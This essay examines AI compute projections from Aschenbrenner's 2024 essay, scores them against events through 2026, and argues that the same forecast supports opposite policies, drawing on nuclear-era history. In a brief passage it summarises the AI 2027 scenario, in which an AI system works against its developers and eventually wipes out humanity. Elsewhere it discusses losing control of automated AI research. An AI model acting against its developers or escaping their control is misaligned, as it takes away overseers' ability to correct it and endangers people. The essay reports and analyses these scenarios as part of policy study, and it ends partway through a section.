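# Opposite policies argued from the same AI compute projections

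## The compute projection and how it has held up

A compute projection extends past growth in computing power to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that AI far beyond human ability could follow within about a year. Writers who accept roughly these trends have since used them to argue for opposite policies, some for a national race to build advanced AI and others for a worldwide halt.

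Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, and also the chips that supply it. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Because the counts are so large, people in the field use orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold, and half an OOM is roughly threefold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. Aschenbrenner describes the difference as a 3,000- to 10,000-fold increase in four years.

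Training compute is useful for forecasting because of scaling laws, measured regularities in which a model's errors shrink smoothly as that compute grows. Aschenbrenner estimates that this pattern has held across more than 15 orders of magnitude. It also appears in practical skills such as coding, where OpenAI reported steady gains across six orders of magnitude.

Better training methods also help. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, each chip does the work of ten. Forecasters call this saving algorithmic efficiency, and they define effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), growth in effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth from hardware and the growth from algorithms.

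### How the 2024 projection reaches 100,000-fold

Aschenbrenner put growth in physical training compute at about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, the average for leading systems over a decade and a half. He used the same rate for algorithmic progress, based on a nine-year record in image recognition and on Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Together, the two rates give one OOM a year, or a 10,000-fold increase over the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

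The essay's headline number is ten times larger because Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the clusters of chips that companies were planning instead of extending the long-run average. A cluster costing tens of billions of dollars would add two OOMs over GPT-4, which he thought very likely by the end of 2027. One costing $100 billion or more would add nearly three, which he called plausible, partly because of rumours about Microsoft and OpenAI. For algorithms, he gave a range of one to three OOMs, with a best guess of two.

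| OOMs gained, GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3 | 5 | 6 |

He states the totals but not the middle entry for physical compute, which must be three for the sum to come to five. If he had used the figure he considered very likely, the best guess would be four, the same as the trend line.

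The calculation leaves out a third group of gains, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". These changes let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step before answering, or using a web browser. He thought they were about as important as the other two sources of growth, but said they were the hardest to quantify.

### From effective compute to AGI and superintelligence

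To turn OOMs into a prediction about what a machine could do, Aschenbrenner graded past models by school age. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute, so he reasoned that about five more should produce a similar gain, to roughly the level of experts with doctorates. With unhobbling, the result would be an agent that could work on a project for weeks, like a remote colleague. This is his "AGI by 2027". AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, but his working test is whether a system could fully replace an AI researcher or engineer.

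His conversion of OOMs to abilities rested on a single interval and an analogy he called highly imperfect. At three OOMs, the low end of his range, the second jump would also be considerably smaller than the one he used for comparison. He named other ways the projection could fail, chiefly that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and allowed "a very real chance things stall out". He expected progress through the OOMs to slow sharply after the early 2030s, because the easy gains from specialised chips run out and spending cannot keep multiplying once a cluster costs a noticeable share of national income. AGI would therefore arrive either fairly soon or possibly much later.

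Aschenbrenner's argument that AI will reach superintelligence, becoming far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, starts with an estimate of how many automated researchers the world's chips could run. He expected tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought either an hour on one chip or about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, so all those chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match nearly 200 million people. Aschenbrenner sets half of the chips aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers.

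Human researchers had been improving algorithms by half an OOM a year, or five OOMs a decade. He argued that the automated workforce could compress that decade into a year or less, which would repeat the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump from an expert-level starting point. In this intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do it faster. Because experiments need chips, and chips would be scarce, he assumed that about a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, which he considered conservative.

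### Growth in compute and algorithms since 2024

Training compute has grown faster than his long-run rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. Four years at that rate would add 2.8 OOMs, so the language-model trend alone would nearly reach the third OOM, which was a stretch on the 2024 averages.

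Training compute has not followed that line so closely. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 12 to 60 times GPT-4's compute, or between one and two OOMs. Developers have also moved effort into post-training, the further training on feedback and practice problems that follows a model's main run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, according to a December post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter noted that the largest ones may have used more. Even so, some models near the frontier of ability seem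 to have used at most about a dozen times as much compute as GPT-4, and possibly only two or three times as much.

The hardware for much bigger runs is nevertheless arriving roughly on schedule. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Training one model on that whole site for three months would use about 675 times GPT-4's compute, which is 2.8 OOMs. Whether any company will do so is a commercial question, and the last two years suggest that companies often prefer to use their chips for experiments and post-training.

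Some of the growth in compute looks hard to sustain. Chipmakers' quarterly sales of AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The compute used in single training runs can grow faster than the supply of new chips for a while, if runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer. But Epoch AI estimates that about a third of past scaling came from longer runs, and that runs will reach a sensible limit of nine months around 2027. It still expects the main trends to continue through 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that fivefold annual growth until then would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's.

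Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen since 2024, and so has the uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and estimated about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. At the low end, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a gain of only 7.5-fold to methods the whole industry shares, compared with nearly 5,000-fold from compute over the same period. But it also finds that individual developers differ in efficiency by up to 61-fold.

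It would be misleading to multiply Epoch's fivefold by Ho's tenfold and conclude that effective compute grows 50-fold a year, far faster than Aschenbrenner projected. Ho's figure includes post-training, much of which Aschenbrenner counted as unhobbling, and Ho suspects that better training data accounts for a large part of it. Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. In one set of experiments Ho describes, a Transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at thirty times that compute. Such gains come partly from the extra hardware, so multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic growth wrongly treats them as separate factors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses Aschenbrenner's method and conservatively estimates the combined growth at tenfold a year, the same as his 2024 rate.

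Scale-dependence would also slow an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers could not get these gains without larger training runs. Ho gives about a 15% chance to the essay's scenario of five OOMs of software progress in a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this would slow progress but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the result much. This is a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, raises a different limit, that millions of virtual researchers may be unable to divide up their work and recombine it fast enough. There is some direct evidence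 that AI is speeding up software work at AI companies, though the speedup is far from an explosion. On OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the share of working days on which contributors completed very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

### The forecasts scored against events

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal website, checked the essay's dated claims as of 21 May 2026 and judged that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Aschenbrenner expected models to do well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score was about 60% when he wrote and 94% by May 2026. He also predicted that models would gain a great deal from thinking longer before they answer, and OpenAI released the first such "reasoning" models in September 2024. The scorecard acknowledges that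 readers of chip-industry reports could have worked out many of the infrastructure predictions themselves.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a much wider set of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast, more boldly than most, that AI would score 32% on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though when Todd wrote in October the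 result still awaited formal validation, which could take several years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a very rapid AI takeoff, has been among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

Forecasts based on trend lines have held up, though it mattered which trend they used. Todd attributes his errors to placing his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Epoch AI finds the same break on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, above even the recent trend. The acceleration came with a new way of using models, while the compute in many final training runs grew slowly or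 fell.

The forecast may be coming true through unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner did not include in his sum. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, written in autumn 2025 after a reading group had worked through the essay, found its predictions for basic models disappointing and its predictions for unhobbling very good, and raised the question of whether that combination would count as vindication. It probably would vindicate the date, but it is weaker support for the method, since nobody can extend a factor along a straight line without quantifying it.

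### The high-schooler comparison

The conversion from OOMs to abilities drew criticism from the start. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that models and people have different mixes of skills, so placing them on one scale hides important differences. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but similar models invented legal cases for court filings and suggested putting glue in pizza sauce. GPT-4 never scored above 10% on arithmetic with five-digit numbers. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% and the average person 84%. Kannegieter took these failures as signs that models match patterns in their training data and cannot reason, and that more compute alone would not fix this.

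That diagnosis has not held up. Within about two years of the article, models were solving mathematical problems that had defeated everyone, which systems that only recombined known text would not do. His point about the axis has held up better. AI can now do mathematics beyond nearly all humans, yet Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Slow adoption may explain part of this, as Aschenbrenner also expected, but a person with the same mathematical ability could usually do much of the other work that AI does not yet do.

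The newer measures avoid the schoolroom comparison but don't fully serve its purpose. Epoch's index shows how fast models improve, but no score on it marks the point where a model can do an AI researcher's job. The "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, comes closer. It is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models passed that in April. An AI researcher's projects last weeks or months, and Aschenbrenner's deadline for automating them is the end of 2027.

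## Why one projection can support opposite policies

Four documents published between June 2024 and November 2025 recommend four different policies, and all of them appeal to compute. They allow a check of the simplest explanation for the policy dispute, which is that the two sides hold different forecasts. If that were so, better data on chips and algorithms would eventually bring together the people who want a race and the people who want a halt.

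### Four documents and their forecasts

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to run its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and wanted the democracies to reach superintelligence before China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, prefer deterrence, in which rival states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

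*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build advanced AI together, without the United States or China. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the first paper, is a different person from Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, the lead author of the second.

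| Document | Compute claim | Date for AGI or superintelligence | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | About 100,000-fold growth in effective compute from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027; superintelligence by the end of the decade | A US government project that gets there before China |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Exponential growth for decades; scaling laws that hold over 15 orders of magnitude | AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence; no year attached | Deterrence through threatened sabotage |
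| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | The compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year | Hard to predict, possibly soon; outside experts' median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033 | An enforced international halt |
| Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) | The US controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5% | Many experts expect superhuman general AI in 5–10 years, which the authors call highly uncertain | A joint project of middle-sized economies |

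Only Aschenbrenner derives his forecast year from compute. Hendrycks and colleagues include a chart of exponential growth and report a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its scores on standard tests, but they use these to argue that chips are worth controlling, much as governments control enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues take their dates from other forecasters.

Abecassis and colleagues focus mainly on the gap in compute between countries. They count top-end chips equivalent to about 1.08 million Nvidia H100s in the United States in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. They also project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, or about 2.4-fold a year, and conclude that no middle-sized country can keep up alone. The growth curve doesn't determine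 the gap, because world compute could keep growing while countries' shares evened out, or stop growing while the shares stayed the same.

All four treat compute as a main source of AI ability and expect AI to speed up AI research, though they don't share a single forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with the same tenfold speedup that Aschenbrenner assumed. Scher and colleagues think automated research could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the gaps between countries could widen dramatically once AI models accelerate their own development.

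Aschenbrenner and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues both use the same estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, and both draw on the same Epoch AI study. Aschenbrenner, who argues for a race, uses the estimate to argue that AGI is close. Scher and colleagues, who argue for a halt, use it to argue that a limit on training compute would not hold by itself, because each year a smaller and cheaper run would reach the same ability. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well.

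These writers also treat one another's policies as competing responses to the same situation. Scher and colleagues list racing ahead, for which they cite Aschenbrenner, alongside a joint global project and a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues consider and reject a hands-off approach, a voluntary moratorium and a national or international monopoly. Their objections concern treaty enforcement, sabotage and the difficulty of controlling AI, not the growth rates.

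### A reply that accepts the timeline and rejects the race

The most direct exchange came within days of Aschenbrenner's essay. On 6 June 2024, Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, posted a reply, speaking for himself and not necessarily for MIRI. He thought Aschenbrenner's arguments for early AGI had many holes, but he agreed with the basic point that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away, not 50 or more. He did not endorse the 2027 date, and his case does not depend on counting orders of magnitude. He also agreed that the technology could kill everyone and that AI companies were careless about guarding their secrets.

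Aschenbrenner and Bensinger disagree about how likely researchers are to learn to reliably control systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner describes the problem as unsolved but solvable, though he says things could easily go wrong. Bensinger considers success in the time available so unlikely that no plan should depend on it. He thinks superintelligence built with anything like current knowledge would kill everyone, including its makers, so it hardly matters which country builds it first. He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, he wanted them to confine frontier work to a few monitored clusters, with the same rules for every signatory and no exemption for governments.

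Bensinger also did not assume there would be a race. In the discussion under his post, he judged that China's leaders had remarkably little interest in AGI, and he expected them to worry more about losing a race than they wanted to win one. He thought Aschenbrenner was inventing a future dilemma and then looking for a complicated way out of it. His view of China was a guess about its intentions in 2024, and the evidence about those intentions can change even if the compute trend does not.

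Aschenbrenner and Bensinger both rely heavily on a short timeline, but Aschenbrenner sees it as the reason to hurry and Bensinger as the reason to stop. Bensinger allowed that controllable superintelligence might be a realistic prospect if it were 50 or 150 years away and researchers understood the technical fundamentals. A much longer forecast would weaken both arguments.

One commenter attributed the whole dispute to different estimates of the odds of disaster. Staking everything on a treaty looks riskier than racing if the odds are 5%, but less risky if they are 90%. This explains much of the dispute, but not the disagreement about whether China is racing at all.

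A single forecast can also lead to opposite policies. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, tells one story until late 2027, when the leading US company finds signs that its best AI system is working against its developers. A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to carry on. In one ending it does, for fear of losing the US lead over China, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it slows down, replaces the suspect system with one that humans can oversee, and people stay in charge. Both endings share the same history of compute and research progress up to the decision. Everything after that depends on the committee's choice and on the scenario's assumptions about what would follow, including that the US lead is large enough to give up some of it for caution. Its authors offered the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation.

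### What an argument needs besides the projection

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a conclusion when the evidence is compatible with more than one. For AI policy, the arguments have roughly this form:

- P, the projection: compute and algorithms keep improving at something like the recent pace, and AI becomes able to do AI research within a few years or a decade.
- S, claims about strategic effects: what rival states, companies and the AI systems themselves would do if a country raced, threatened, pooled its efforts or stopped.
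- V, values: which outcomes are worst, and how much risk of one is worth accepting to avoid another.

P + S + V → policy

The projection does not determine policy if it is compatible with two sets of premises that lead to different policies. Aschenbrenner claims that researchers can make superintelligence controllable and that China will race, while Bensinger denies both. The projection is compatible with either position, so it cannot settle which is right.

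By this definition, though, every fact underdetermines every action, even when it comes close to settling what to do. In *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, Gregor Betz (2010) explains that arguments for a policy combine descriptive premises, which identify the consequences of each option, with normative premises, which evaluate those consequences. If a substance is highly toxic, that is a strong reason not to eat it, because almost everyone accepts the missing premise that dying is bad. How close a fact comes to settling a policy therefore depends on how much people disagree about the missing premises.

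For the compute projection, they disagree a great deal, and the gap is wider than in the poison example. A finding of toxicity includes what will happen if people eat the substance. The projection covers what AI may be able to do if development continues, but not what would happen if one country stopped, or if two countries threatened each other's data centres. It therefore supplies only part of the descriptive half of Betz's argument, and S has to supply the rest.

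Doubting the forecast is different from disagreeing about how to respond to it. Kannegieter disputed Aschenbrenner's projection that AGI was likely by 2027, and evidence about AI progress could in principle settle that dispute. If everyone became certain of the projection, Kannegieter's objection would disappear, but the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Bensinger would hardly change. The two problems can interact, because an error in the forecast harms some policies more than others. Bensinger pointed out that if superintelligence took much less compute than Aschenbrenner expected, the United States could do everything right by Aschenbrenner's standards and still fail to monopolise the technology.

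Underdetermination also differs from the gap between "is" and "ought". The philosopher David Hume observed that statements about how the world is never by themselves imply statements about how it ought to be. If that were the only gap, two people with the same values and the same projection would reach the same policy. Hendrycks et al. and Scher et al. come close to being such a pair, yet they support different policies. Scher et al. hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Hendrycks et al. want a tolerance near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, when some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The two groups also agree about control. If people start a full-speed loop of automated AI research, Hendrycks et al. write, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

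They still recommend different policies, mainly because they disagree about facts. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that militaries want the same dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that states would break a treaty backed by neither verification nor a threat of force. Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors could verify a halt, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They would also let governments disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions failed, which brings them closer to the deterrence camp than the word "treaty" suggests. Studies of chip tracking and past inspections are directly relevant to this disagreement, and they would not need to measure how fast compute is growing.

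Some critics think the schema also needs a rule for choosing. *The Leopold Model*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's essay, traces his conclusion partly to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its own act will cause and takes other agents' choices as given. Under that rule, each side in a race concludes that its only option is to win. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a decision procedure that others may share, which makes cooperation between similar agents easier to justify. Changing the rule helps only if governments reason alike in the relevant way, which is itself a claim about strategic effects.

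Public arguments may also change the strategic premises in S, though they cannot change the speed of chips. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his choice of a national-security framing makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If officials come to believe that a race is inevitable, they may start one. It is hard to tell how large this effect is, since governments had reasons to compete in AI before June 2024.

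### Science that does not settle a policy dispute

Daniel Sarewitz described a similar pattern well before the current debate about AI. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argued that more research on subjects such as climate change and nuclear waste often brings more conflict because of an "excess of objectivity", meaning that scientists establish so many sound facts about a large and complex subject that each side can select accurate ones to support the action it already favours.

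One of his cases is especially close to the argument about AI because both sides relied on the same findings. Oceanographers planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the oceans, and biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council studied the question but could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the report as permission to proceed, while the biologists thought it vindicated their opposition.

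Sarewitz concludes that such a controversy exists only because people's values and interests conflict, and that politics must deal with those conflicts before science can help. This fits the whales, since each group cared most about something the other did not, but it fits AI less well. Values divide some of the camps, for instance over how bad it would be to live under Chinese dominance. But Hendrycks and colleagues and Scher and colleagues would still disagree about verification even if they shared the same values, and research could narrow that disagreement.

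Roger Pielke's chapter *Values*, in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), gives a more useful test. He holds that the role of science depends on how far people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. In his thought experiment, about fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so information about where it is heading and how soon it will arrive will more or less decide whether they go down to the basement. If the same people had to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides together.

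Nearly everyone in AI policy wants humanity to survive, but they disagree about which policies would protect it. Aschenbrenner and Bensinger agree that superintelligence is a few years off. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build it first, and Bensinger thinks that race would get people killed. A better forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would not help them decide whether to race.

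A 2008 review in American Scientist objected that Pielke drew too firm a line between his two kinds of politics, because the line moves as knowledge grows and experts sometimes serve the public by narrowing its choices. The reviewer's example was Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which accepted regulated research on human embryos up to 14 days old and ruled it out afterwards, setting a limit that most people could accept in a bitter dispute. A compute cap might work the same way if rival states could agree on a number. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, so for now the number would be a cautious guess.

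The objection is a good one, and it suggests that evidence on whether developers can control very capable systems, or whether inspectors can find hidden chips, could make the argument about AI more like the tornado case. Another year of data on compute growth would mostly confirm what the participants already accept.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke uses the term "stealth issue advocates" for people who blur this distinction by hiding a preferred policy behind a show of neutral science. The term does not fit the four documents' authors, who state their policies openly and defend them with arguments about strategy. It would fit an official who showed a legislature only the growth curve and claimed that the data require a national project or a ban.

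### Agreed physics and divided policy, 1945 to 1949

The first years of the nuclear age are a harder test of the idea, because the technical facts were much firmer than any AI forecast. After August 1945 nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and informed people expected other countries to build one eventually, though they disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the US government's wartime science, had warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four.

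The first American proposal was to put nuclear technology under international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, written for the State Department, set out a path towards eliminating nuclear weapons. It relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment, so its success depended on Soviet cooperation, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, then added penalties for violators that no country could veto. He told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes the bargain as intrusive inspection of everyone in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union demanded a rewrite, and negotiations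 lasted until it tested a bomb in 1949.

The scheme's failure makes it look more eccentric than it was. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the proposals made from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical plans for international control can attract broad support.

Bertrand Russell (1948) wanted much the same result as Baruch and proposed to get it with threats. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he recalled that once Russia had rejected the Baruch proposals, he had urged the countries in favour of international control to form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it joined the scheme and admitted inspectors. He conceded in the same letter that compulsory inspection would legally be an act of war.

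Hendrycks and colleagues say Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, and they cite him as a precedent for states that might attack a rival's AI project. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell instead made a conditional threat to prevent a war, and later misdescribed his own position. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it, according to The Spectator (1996). The 1948 letter supports Blitz's reading, though whether such a threat keeps the peace depends on how the other side responds.

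Other Americans drew a third conclusion, that the United States should build more bombs. They expected Moscow to build its own bombs whatever Washington offered, and they wanted the bomb to offset a larger Soviet army in Europe. Their policy won, and according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, the attempt at control failed "and the nuclear arms race ensued".

In 1950, TIME's *Background For War* set out arguments for and against an immediate war with the Soviet Union. The argument for war was that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink, even if the United States kept making more bombs each month than the Soviet Union. Once 500 bombs could be decisive, a larger stockpile would mean little. The same argument, that a lead loses its value over time, recurs in disputes about what a few months' advantage in AI would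 be worth.

These policies all responded to the fact that the US monopoly on atomic bombs would not last. The advocates of international control hoped to trade the monopoly away while it still gave the US leverage, Russell hoped to use it as a threat, and the advocates of more bombs hoped to replace it with a permanent lead. They disagreed about strategic effects: whether Stalin would accept inspection, whether he would yield to a threat, and how long a numerical lead would matter. They also differed over values, but Baruch and Russell both wanted inspection and international control, and different estimates of Soviet behaviour were enough to separate them. People divided this widely over a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, so greater confidence in the compute projection is unlikely to unite the camps in AI policy.

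The technical facts still mattered because they affected those strategic claims. According to The Spectator, Russell changed his mind only after it became known that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb. The new weapon changed what a threat of war would lead to, and therefore which policy he was willing to defend.

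## The argument for a US national project to win a race

Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of a race to superintelligence, and growth in effective compute is only the start of his case. The rest consists of claims about war, China and government, most of which he makes in two chapters of his essay, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*. The argument needs six added premises:

1. Superintelligence will give the leading state a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
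2. China will make an all-out effort to build it, and can compete.
3. A victory by an authoritarian state would be far worse than an American one.
4. Developers can solve the safety problems if the leader is about two years ahead, but hardly if it is two months ahead.
5. A treaty cannot replace the lead, because a state could too easily break out of it.
6. Only the government can run the effort.

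Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its democratic allies must build superintelligence first, through a national project, and keep a wide lead while they do it. He does not want the race to end in conquest, so once the United States is clearly going to win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and give up their own projects. He models this on the nuclear energy bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with civil nuclear technology and they agreed not to build bombs.

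### Premise 1: a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally need three to five times as many troops. The US-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, mainly in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth.

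He argues that superintelligence could create such a lead much faster. Billions of automated scientists might do a century of military research in less than a decade, or at least ten years' worth each year. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead would have the coalition's advantage. If the intelligence explosion were very rapid, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest case, a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. These are conjectures, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum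 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's view but doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, comparing the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that fear of a disarming strike is enough to make a state quicker to launch in a crisis, so the prospect of such a strike could make war more likely even if it would fail.

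A different objection is that countries gain more power from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His main example is the American rise past Britain. Germany led in chemicals, the celebrated new industry of the period, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and trained more engineers to use it. With Allan Dafoe, Ding has applied similar reasoning to armed forces, using electricity as the historical case.

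In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this work to argue that the case for racing holds only if superintelligence resembles the atomic bomb, a single development that shifts the balance of power at once. If AI instead improves military power gradually, other states can keep up by developing and adopting it themselves, and no state gains a decisive advantage.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades, because firms, professions and laws change slowly even when the technology changes fast. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. A compute projection covers only progress in methods. The small economic effect Todd finds so far fits their view well.

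Aschenbrenner's partial reply is that the earliest superintelligences might be decisive even before they were widely deployed, if they could hack and shut down an older military. Such an attack would need no new factories or retrained workers, so slow adoption would do little to prevent it. His drone fleets and interceptors do need factories, so the objection applies more strongly to them. How decisive a lead would be therefore depends heavily on whether software alone could disable a nuclear power's forces, and growth in compute is poor evidence about that.

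### Premise 2: China's effort

Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and he thought the United States should plan for it. He did not claim that China was already racing in 2024. He argued that China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms.

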